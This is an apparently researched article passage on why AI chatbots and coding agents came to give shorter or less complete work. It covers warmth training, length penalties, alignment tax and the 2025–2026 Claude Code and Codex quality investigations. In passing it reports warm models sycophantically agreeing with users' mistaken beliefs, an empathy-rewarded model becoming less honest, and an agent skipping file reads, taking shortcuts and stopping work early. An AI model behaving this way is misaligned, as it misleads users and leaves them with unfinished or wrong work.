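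The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, higher than the average for plain questions. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and about 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Warm models were more likely to go along with the mistake. Researchers call this sycophancy, and OpenAI had seen it in a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

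Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control like the reverse training in the Japanese experiment. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct and emotionally neutral style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and one improved. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. The training claim predicts this result.

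On standard tests of general knowledge and school maths, the warm versions scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Most of the damage appeared in open conversation, so it looks like a change in behaviour rather than simply a loss of ability.

Warm models also gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters, 16% fewer than the originals' 877. A short answer to a trivia question can still be complete, so this is not necessarily a sign of laziness. Length also explains little of the increase in errors, since the effect of warmth only fell from 7.4 to 7.0 points when the team adjusted for it.

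The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the replies, which required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details and keep code blocks "exactly as provided". The training was therefore not meant to give the models examples of shortened code. If a warm model did start leaving code out, the cause would have to be the tone. The study did not include any coding, but its models are good candidates for testing on Aider's refactoring tasks for this reason.

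### The dispute over warmth

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warmth was not to blame. They rebuilt the training data from the same source on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made two versions: a warm one and a neutral one that kept the original replies. They then trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version.

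Training on the neutral replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama's score fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of reply. A DeepSeek model's maths score fell from 82% to 55% after neutral training and to 59% after warm training. Shi and colleagues concluded that most of the loss occurred because the models were trained on long chats but tested on single questions. When the team used a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, most of the losses shrank, even with warm replies.

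This is a serious objection to comparing a warm model with its original. It is a weaker objection to comparing warm and cold models, because both were trained on rewritten versions of the same chats. The neutral replies in the later study had not been rewritten, so comparing them with the warm ones mixes the effect of tone with the effect of anything else the rewriting changed.

The two studies also used different tests. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers to every question on their four main tasks. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for misconceptions and for one of their medical tests, which gave the models little room to be agreeable. On their trivia questions, which required written answers, two of the warm models scored 4 points below their neutral counterparts, but the third scored 9 points above. The trivia test accepted only closely matching answers, so it could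 mark down a correct answer for being chattier.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt also gave mixed results. With the same warm prompt, GPT-4o-mini's maths score fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, while Llama's rose from 39.0% to 64.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long prompt happened to help Llama reason. In a small further experiment, they rewarded one model for empathy, and it became worse at recalling facts and less honest. That result came from a single run, but it is evidence against the claim in their title.

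The teams don't agree on how to measure warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used a measure related to HumT, which compares phrases such as "my friend said" and "the stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that this score matched people's judgements of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, less often than chance. But warmth and empathy are not identical, and people in the earlier study did rate the warm models' answers as warmer. Warmth also differs from sounding human. In the data Cheng and colleagues examined, the correlation between the two was 0.45, where 1 would mean that they always rise together.

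Warmth training can probably make a model less accurate in conversation, mainly by making it more agreeable. The 7-point figure comes from one set of data and one way of training, and there is no reason to expect the same loss when a company trains a model for warmth and accuracy together.

### Ordinary post-training makes models less like people

All of these experiments started with finished assistants, which companies had already post-trained. Post-training generally makes models more useful and, on some measures, less human-like.

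Binz and colleagues measured the second effect by the probability a model gave to each response a person made. In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters and pressed E if a string was an English word and R if it was not. A model scored well if it gave a high probability to the key the participant pressed, including when the participant was wrong.

Post-training for following instructions made this fit worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and post-training for reasoning by 0.14. These effects were small but appeared in almost every comparison. The assistants also guessed people's most likely responses less accurately than the base models did. If the assistants fit worse only because they were more certain of their answers and so missed the randomness in human behaviour, they should have guessed those responses at least as accurately.

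The gap has also grown. Among the Qwen models, it went from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so the newest assistants may still resemble people as well as older ones did, even though post-training now moves them further from their base models.

When Binz and colleagues asked models to predict a participant's responses, telling them the participant's age, nationality, education and other details made almost no difference. These models did not use the description to work out how that individual would behave, though a prompt describing a careless person may still change how a model writes.

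Writing style shows a similar shift. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and assistants continue essays, stories, news articles and other texts from openings written by people. One AI-text detector flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models', even though the team had matched the lengths. The assistants also used fewer long phrases found in a large collection of older web text. Such detectors may partly be recognising chatbot habits, so a low score does not prove that a text reads like human writing.

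Tone may have moved in the opposite direction. Chatbot answers scored higher on HumT than ordinary web pages did, and Cheng and colleagues suggested that post-training is responsible. However, they did not compare the answers with text from the base models. A model could well learn to open with "Happy to help!" while getting worse at predicting what people do.

These results seem to support a trade-off, but it could explain the complaints about lazy chatbots only if updates made assistants more human-like and less useful. The results suggest that more of the usual post-training would make a model less like people in its choices and style. GPT-4 changed in a similar way between March and June 2023, when it gave fewer opinions and skipped more steps.

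An update could still have made a model warmer or more conversational, and these studies did not measure GPT-4 Turbo's tone before and after it became lazy. So it remains possible that later versions declined by becoming more human, but only in tone and warmth. The explanation fits poorly with what researchers know about human choices and writing style.

Centaur, which had extra training on human responses, would be the next model to test. Binz and colleagues found that its predictions of people's responses improved by 0.28 standard deviations, twice the average loss from reasoning training. If imitating people more closely makes a model a worse assistant, Centaur should do worse on ordinary tasks than a copy of its base model given the same amount of unrelated training.

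### Did any of them measure missing code?

The losses these teams found were mostly in factual accuracy. Warmth raised error rates by about 7 points in the study with the largest effect, and expressing feelings lowered truthfulness by less than 2 points. Models made to sound less human did not clearly outperform the control, and making a model pass as human caused no overall loss on the few tests reported. None of these results came from asking a model to write a program.

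Only Shi and colleagues tested coding. They used HumanEval, 164 short exercises in which a model completes a Python function and a program tests the result. The table shows the share of exercises each model solved before training, after training on the neutral replies, and after training on the warm ones.

| Model | Before | Neutral replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 44% | 47% |
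| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 63% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 63% | 61% | 66% |

The warm models never did worse than the neutral ones, so there is no sign that warmth made them worse at code. Their leads of 3 and 5 points amount to about five and eight exercises, which could be luck. Qwen3 lost 13 points with both kinds of reply, which again suggests that the training data caused the drop.

In the experiment with the smaller, matched set of examples, the team compared training on warm replies with training on replies whose tone depended on the subject, such as a direct tone for maths. Llama solved 50% of the exercises after the warm training and 32% after the subject-dependent training. For the other two models, the results of the two kinds of training were within 3 percentage points of each other. The largest difference in the coding results therefore favours the consistently warm model,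 but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one model.

An answer with a placeholder instead of working code would fail HumanEval's tests, so a large increase in placeholders should have lowered the warm models' scores. A small increase could have gone unnoticed, because the scores do not separate missing code from wrong code. The exercises are also short, and GPT-4 Turbo was rarely lazy on short exercises. Nobody in these studies counted placeholders or set a task long enough to make them likely.

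## How training can make answers shorter or less complete

Training can shorten a chatbot's answers without making it more human-like. The judges in preference training may favour short answers, a company may penalise length to save computing time, or training for an unrelated goal may weaken a skill the model already had.

### Rewards for length and for brevity

In preference training, people usually judge only some of the chatbot's answers. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then use a form of reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

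A developer can also add a term for length to the reward:

```
reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100)
```

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The number λ sets the cost of 100 tokens, and a negative λ turns the cost into a bonus. Suppose a model writes three answers to a request for a program, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Reward, λ = −0.5 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 4 |
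|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete program with padding | 1,000 | 19 | 24 | 9 | −21 |
| Complete program | 600 | 20 | 23 | 14 | −4 |
| Template with placeholders | 200 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 4 |

The judge gave the complete program the highest score, and it still ranks first under a light penalty for length. A small bonus for length puts the padded version first. A heavy penalty puts the template first, even though the judge gave it the lowest score.

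The complete program scores 8 points more than the template but is 400 tokens longer, so the two tie at λ = 2. If the program had been 1,000 tokens long, they would have tied at λ = 1. A penalty per token is therefore most likely to favour templates on long tasks, which is also where Aider found GPT-4 Turbo to be lazy.

Preference training tends to make answers longer unless there is a penalty for length. Reward models often give long answers higher scores regardless of quality, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary preference training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that accounted for length, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*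 (2025) describes similar growth in answers, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

If preference training taught models to leave things out, as the December 2025 study of laziness suggested, the developers or their judges probably pushed against the usual tendency towards longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work in which corrections for length often went too far and made models perform worse.

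Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a penalty of the form shown above on a small Llama model. As they raised λ from zero, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on trivia questions that required a written answer fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge did not change. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Copies trained without the penalty kept their original accuracy, so the penalty caused the loss.

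This looks much like what happened to the warm models, which also gave shorter answers and made more mistakes in open conversation, although nobody had trained this model to be warm. The experiment shows that pressure to keep answers short can by itself make a model less useful. However, the team measured wrong answers to trivia questions, not omissions, and did not test long programs.

The training algorithm itself can introduce a length bias. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model answer the same prompt several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that GRPO divides the credit for an answer evenly among its tokens. If a correct answer earns one unit of credit, each token gets 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.0025 in a 400-token answer, so the shorter answer is reinforced more strongly. Penalties for wrong answers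 are divided the same way, which favours longer wrong answers because each token gets a smaller penalty. In the paper's experiments, training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone, so this bias is unlikely to be the cause of short answers overall.

### Penalties that teach a model to stop early

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, and the company pays for every token, so some developers penalise length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek offers in its app, lists a length penalty among the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek also trained a variant, Speciale, with a weaker penalty. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) recommended the standard model for daily use and said Speciale was better at complex tasks but used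 more tokens.

DeepSeek thus knowingly offered one model that kept its output shorter and one that did not. The length penalty may not explain the whole difference, since DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and used an extra reward method for mathematical proofs.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) provides the best evidence that a model can learn to stop early. It trained models on puzzles under a fixed token limit, then tested them on competition mathematics under both the same limit and a much larger one. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed after this training.

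| Model | Limit in training | Change at that limit | Change at a larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4,000 tokens | +31.1 | −25.0 at 64,000 |
| Gemma | 2,000 tokens | +21.7 | −15.0 at 16,000 |
| Nemotron | 2,000 tokens | +0.6 | −10.6 at 16,000 |

The trained models did better under the old limit but could not make good use of a longer one. Nemotron levelled off at 49.4%, while the untrained version reached 60.0% when it could write 16,000 tokens. This would be expected if the models had learned to finish within the old limit and kept doing so after it was removed. A company that trained a model this way and tested it only under that limit would measure an improvement and miss that the model had become worse for users with hard problems.

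Shortening answers can also make them more accurate, however. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. On many of their mathematics and coding tests, accuracy was highest at a medium length. On problems from one competition, the best penalised version of a Qwen model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. With longer reasoning, a model's most common answer was right on more problems, but its individual attempts differed from that answer more often.

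Too strong a length penalty can shorten answers so much that accuracy collapses, as *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports. With the paper's own, gentler penalty, most answers to easy school maths problems no longer contained a marked reasoning phase, though answers to hard ones still did. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that suggests search queries, explains that a simple length penalty fails because it does not distinguish outputs that are short because the case is obvious from those that are short because the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

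A length penalty or bonus can also change which answers training reinforces, including answers whose own scores stay the same. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 6, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 7.5, so training makes the answer that scored 8 more likely. If the answer that scored 6 is also the shortest and gets a 4-point bonus for brevity, the average rises to 8.5, and training makes the answer that scored 8 less likely.

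Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that one published method of length control reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers when scores were graded, but for only 0.3% when scores were pass or fail. The risk is therefore greater for essays and advice than for code that a program can test.

Their own method first uses quality alone to decide which answers to reinforce, then gives a bonus to the shorter ones among them. It made answers about 30% shorter and kept 98 to 102% of the average gain from training for quality. Two older methods kept 68 to 76% of that gain at a similar length. One of these came from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which reported no such loss in its own tests, so whether shortening appears to reduce the gain depends partly on who runs the tests.

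*DLER* (2025) also disputes that length penalties must reduce accuracy, and attributes most of the losses in earlier studies to poor training technique. But one of its runs, on a small dataset, made outputs 55% shorter and lowered accuracy on some tasks. Selectively merging model parameters restored the accuracy, with outputs still 47% shorter.

Most of these experiments counted the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and a model that reasons less may still write every line of a program. GPT-4 Turbo had no separate reasoning phase in 2023, so a length penalty could have shortened only the text users saw. None of the experiments counted placeholders left in place of code.

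### When training for one goal weakens another

The term "alignment tax", which Binz and colleagues applied to human-likeness, usually refers to a loss of useful skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a drop from 62 to 59 is a tax of 3 points. The paper treats this loss as forgetting. Later training changes the same parameters that earlier skills depend on, and the new examples may not reinforce those skills.

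*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises two studies in which training weakened models' general abilities. In one, preference training lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. In the other, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made it safer also reduced its general abilities more.

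The survey calls the loss inevitable, but other recent work does not support that. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added examples about AI behaviour to the pre-training text and found only a marginal effect on general abilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes training for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage to avoid the forgetting that often comes with separate stages. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing preference examples that do less damage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews the evidence and recommends measuring safety, preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

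An experiment by Weng and colleagues gives a clear example of one goal weakening another. They used a reward model's scores to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese open model, on requests for writing, decisions and instruction-following. The table shows the results on three tests, with and without length control.

| Training | Following instructions | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens |
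|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 6,571 |
| For quality only | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 |
| With their length control | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 |
| With the two older methods | 36.6 and 37.3 | 50.0 and 49.2 | 78.8 and 77.9 | 4,780 and 4,935 |

Training for quality raised the average of the three tests from 43.0 to 60.3, but the model lost almost 13 points on following instructions, which the average alone doesn't show. Controlling length then lowered that score by another 1 to 4 points. Most of the loss occurred while the outputs were getting longer, so a model can get worse at following instructions even when its answers aren't getting shorter.

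Kathy McKeown suggested that safety training could have had a similar side effect on GPT-4 in 2023, when its answers about prime numbers became very short. *EvalSafetyGap* describes some evidence that post-training changes refusals and style more readily than knowledge and reasoning. If so, a model that had become too cautious would still be able to do the work. But the survey also notes that this evidence comes from selected models and does not show that reasoning always stays intact.

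### Assistants compared with their base models

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, May 2026) suggests that assistants do not give less complete answers than the base models they came from, as they would if assistant training made them lazy. (This Cheng is not the one behind the HumT score.) The study compared the base and assistant versions of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. Each model answered each of 100 prompts per task 100 times.

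The team measured how uncertain a model was about each next token. A token that is easy to predict adds little information, as in a text that keeps repeating itself. They then compared the uncertainty per token in a model's longer and shorter answers to the same prompt. A negative correlation between length and uncertainty means that the longer answers were more repetitive or predictable.

On coding, the correlation was negative for all three base models and positive for all three assistants. Qwen's rose from −0.41 to 0.61. Across all tasks, the correlation was higher for the assistant than for its base model in 11 of 12 comparisons, and it hardly changed in the other, Llama on sentence completion. So extra length was less likely to be padding in the assistants' answers than in the base models'.

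The assistants also tended to write longer answers, though not always on coding tasks. Dividing the team's figure for total uncertainty by the uncertainty per token gives the average length. From base model to assistant, Llama's coding answers grew from about 280 to 530 tokens, Qwen's stayed close to 400, and Gemma's fell from about 515 to 410. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma's assistant left anything out, because a base model may keep writing after it finishes the program.

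Base models produced some of the laziest answers in the study. When a coding prompt ended with the three backticks that close a block of code, they often returned nothing, probably because those marks tend to end a document in their training text. The team had to remove the marks to get any code. Given a story about an overworked student and a request for a creative solution, one base model only added another question about what she should do. Base models resemble people more closely in their predicted choices and writing style, but these answers are weak evidence that human-likeness makes models lazy, because the cause was a misread document rather than reluctance to work.

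When given an unfinished sentence to complete, the assistants sometimes made a different mistake, commenting on the scene or asking what the user wanted. This fits the conversation claim a little, since they replied to a person instead of doing the task. But the prompts were sent as chat messages, so a reply was a reasonable guess.

Cheng, Tian and Xu say their results are descriptive, not causal, and their measure does not reliably capture usefulness. A string of random words would be highly uncertain but useless, and a program with a missing function could score well. The study is evidence against the idea that assistant training in general makes models lazy. However, users were complaining about changes between versions of an assistant, and the study does not compare versions. A particular change in post-training could still have shortened the answers.

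### Telling these causes apart

The test of the training claim compares human-like and plain copies of one model. Researchers could also use it to study pressure for shorter answers by training two copies of each kind, one of them with a length penalty. If the penalty causes omissions, both penalised copies should leave out more work, whereas the training claim predicts more omissions in both human-like copies.

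Observing released models is a poor way to separate the effects of manner and length, because the two can change together. In the Turing-test study, brief and casual replies were the strongest sign of a human. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Training for brevity might therefore also make a model seem more agreeable, and users could blame its new manner for incomplete answers. In the team's own training experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

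Changing the prompt sometimes restored work that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had left out. This makes forgetting easier to rule out, because a different prompt should not bring back a lost skill. A learned habit of brevity explains these cases better, although the conversation claim would also explain some of them.

A more direct test would be to compare the rewards a company's reward model gives to a complete program and to a version with placeholders, after including any length penalty. Outsiders can do this with open reward models but not with those behind commercial chatbots. They also rarely know whether a new version was trained differently or only has a lower default reasoning effort or a length limit in its system prompt. A length penalty could explain much of what users saw in GPT-4 Turbo, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI used one on that model.

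## Quality drops that companies traced to a cause

A company can check which settings, software and training changed in its own service, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several accounts of their investigations into complaints. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Code, its coding agent, had run for about five weeks with a lower default reasoning effort and for four days with a length limit in its system prompt. Users had noticed worse work, but they could not have known whether the cause was one of these changes or a change in training.

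### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that many developers were complaining that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. In its 23 April post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were not affected.

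On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting influences how much the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, and it used up customers' allowances more slowly. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

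Less reasoning can easily lead to unfinished work. Suppose a user asks for a change to a function that six other files use. An agent that plans first may search for those files and update them all. With less planning, it may edit the function, see that it runs, and stop. If the same model would have found the six files at high effort, the answer is lazy as defined at the start.

The next problem was a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for an edit remain available later. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, to make the next request cheaper. After a long pause the copy is gone, so the servers have to process the whole conversation again for the next request. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to shorten that one request by dropping old reasoning from any session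 idle for more than an hour.

Instead, Claude Code kept dropping the old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of an action, Claude Code dropped the current turn's reasoning too. The model could still see what it had done, but it had less and less of the reasoning behind those actions. If it had planned five changes and made two before the user's lunch break, it could lose the plan for the other three. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers' usage allowances ran out faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

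On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. The same day, it added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 100 words in the final response "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

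The limit applied to the model's messages to the user, not to the code it wrote to files, so it did not directly require placeholders. But it left the model little room to plan in writing or to explain at the end what remained undone, since a 100-word report on 80 files allows about one word per file.

Anthropic found the drop by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning its tests. The length limit is the best-controlled of the three cases because the model stayed the same while the prompt changed. However, Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give the results of the others, and it wrote that the limit had lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes.

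All three changes were meant to save time or tokens. Fortune reported that Anthropic had lowered the effort level to save tokens, while Anthropic itself put more emphasis on the long waits. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a model that reasons less is both faster and cheaper to run. Anthropic was also facing heavy demand. Its head of growth said that usage had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its subscription plans, according to a second Fortune article (24 April 2026).

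Anthropic chose medium effort knowing that it gave slightly worse results, and later called this "the wrong tradeoff". The company also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is true of the models themselves because they did not change.

### Why the changes looked like one long decline

The problems began and ended on different dates and affected different people:

| Dates in 2026 | What was wrong | Who could notice |
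|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort | Users who kept the default setting |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium effort and lost reasoning | Users who kept the default, or returned to a session after an hour |
| 8 to 10 April | Lost reasoning | Users who returned to a session after an hour |
| 11 to 15 April | None of the three | Nobody with the latest version |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit | All users of Claude Code |

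A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have had no problems until 16 April, while one with the default settings could have had problems for five weeks. Users' online reports therefore conflicted, and Anthropic wrote that it first had difficulty telling them from the usual variation in feedback. Fortune published its article on 14 April, during the five days when none of the three problems affected the latest version, so complaints evidently continued after a fix.

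The length limit was also introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared Claude Code on 15 April and 17 April was probably comparing different models with different system prompts. Running both models through the API would have avoided this but missed all three problems. The study of GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots has the same limitation.

Each problem reached users for a different reason. Anthropic's tests detected the effect of medium effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated internal experiments also hid the bug from investigators, who needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code along with related code, Opus 4.7 found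 the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

Several weeks of testing found no problem with the length limit, and the loss appeared only in a broader set of evaluations. Small losses are hard to detect. If a model normally passes 80% of the tasks in a test, testers need about 2,900 attempts with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Users who work with an agent all day may notice a change that a test of a few hundred tasks misses, though they can't easily tell it from bad luck.

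Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that these were in the harness, by which he meant everything around the model, including its settings, rather than in the models themselves.

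### An audit of 6,852 session files

Before Anthropic published its explanation, the most detailed evidence came from a customer. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a report on GitHub arguing that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). A full write-up with the same totals, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), appeared under Vanik's account name, benvanik. It covers 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning from 6,852 session files dated 30 January to 1 April.

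The audit measured what the agent did, which is harder to dismiss than a general impression. These are some of its results:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March | Late March to 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Rewrites of a whole file, as a share of changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |
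| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it has skipped part of the job. In the affected sessions, this sometimes left new code between a comment and the function the comment described. But the agent also rewrote whole files, which takes more output than changing a few lines, so it was not simply writing less.

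The results for March fit Anthropic's explanation. Interruptions rose after the company lowered the default effort, and nearly doubled again around the time the caching bug began. A model that no longer has access to its reasons for earlier choices could well contradict itself more often. The length limit cannot explain any of these results, because the data end two weeks before Anthropic introduced it.

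However, most of the fall in reading came too early for Anthropic's explanation. The number of files read per edit dropped by 4.6 overall, and 3.8 of that drop had happened by the middle period, which ended three days after Anthropic lowered the effort level. The weekly figure fell to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the change. Anthropic gave no cause for this earlier decline in its post-mortem.

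The audit attributed the drop in quality to the model reasoning less. From early March, Claude Code left the text of the reasoning out of the session files, but each block still carried a signature, a coded string whose length closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). The typical block shrank from an estimated 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March, the estimate was about 600.

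These estimates don't fit the simple explanation that the lower default effort caused the trouble, because the reasoning had become shorter before 4 March and did not shrink further afterwards. Users may have set the effort level themselves, or the relation between signatures and reasoning may have changed once the text was hidden. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote in *Issue*, a discussion of the report on the forum Hacker News, that hiding the text affected the display but not the reasoning. The audit's estimates support him on this point, because the decline began before Anthropic hid anything.

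The February decline may have come from a change of model, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month and the audit does not separate these results by model. It may also have come from adaptive reasoning, a feature that lets the model adjust how long it reasons. One user who replied to Cherny on the forum (where he posts as bcherny) took him to be saying that a bug made this feature allow too little reasoning, but Anthropic did not list such a bug among its three causes.

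The user's work also changed. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March, the user was running five to ten or more across ten projects, with some agents starting others. That change alone could alter how often an agent reads before it edits. The early period is also a small baseline. Its 72 edits to unread files made up 6.2% of its edits, which implies about 1,160 edits. Based on the share of actions that were edits, that is about 16,000 tool calls, or only 7% of the total. Even within this period, the weekly ratio of reads to edits fell from 21.8 to 5.2.

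The evidence closest to ordinary complaints about laziness is the least reliable. One user had written a script that stopped Claude from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". The script was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the user had added each phrase after Claude misbehaved, so the script may have caught nothing earlier only because it did not exist yet or contained few phrases.

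The totals also conflict, since the five categories of phrases add up to 149, while the daily counts add up to 176 despite covering only some of the projects. Claude produced the write-up from the user's data, and nobody seems to have checked the sums. The session files show a real change in how the agent worked for one heavy user, but not that Anthropic secretly cut the model's reasoning or how common the change was among other customers.

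### Faults in the servers and in Codex, 2025

The previous autumn, Anthropic had published a similar explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. Starting on 5 August 2025, one bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Those users' later messages were likely to go there too, so some people had far more trouble than others.

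The other two bugs affected how the servers chose each token. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, which could put Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. The other could exclude the most likely token. In the earlier discount example, a model that has written "if price >" might give "50" a probability of 95%. If the server drops that token, the model has to continue with a token from the remaining 5%, and the program may run but be wrong.

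Faults like these cause errors more often than omissions, although an agent that fails repeatedly may also leave a task unfinished. They have no plausible connection with human-like behaviour. Anthropic's evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

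In the same explanation, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The 2026 audit found no clear pattern of this kind. After Anthropic had hidden the reasoning, its estimated length was 18% shorter outside American working hours, when users who blamed busy servers had expected it to be longer. The write-up still concludes that reasoning depended on load. It also calls 5 p.m. the worst hour, although its table gives lower figures for 7 p.m. and 9 p.m.

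OpenAI's inquiry into its coding agent, Codex, found no single fault of comparable size. Users had complained of worse results around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a team of engineers spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. They traced individual complaints to the exact hardware that had handled the request and looked for links between hourly user retention and factors such as the model, software version and time of day.

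The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. A bug in how Codex forces its output into a required format had made some answers switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Neither two extra line breaks in each request nor two months of changes to the prompts made a difference.

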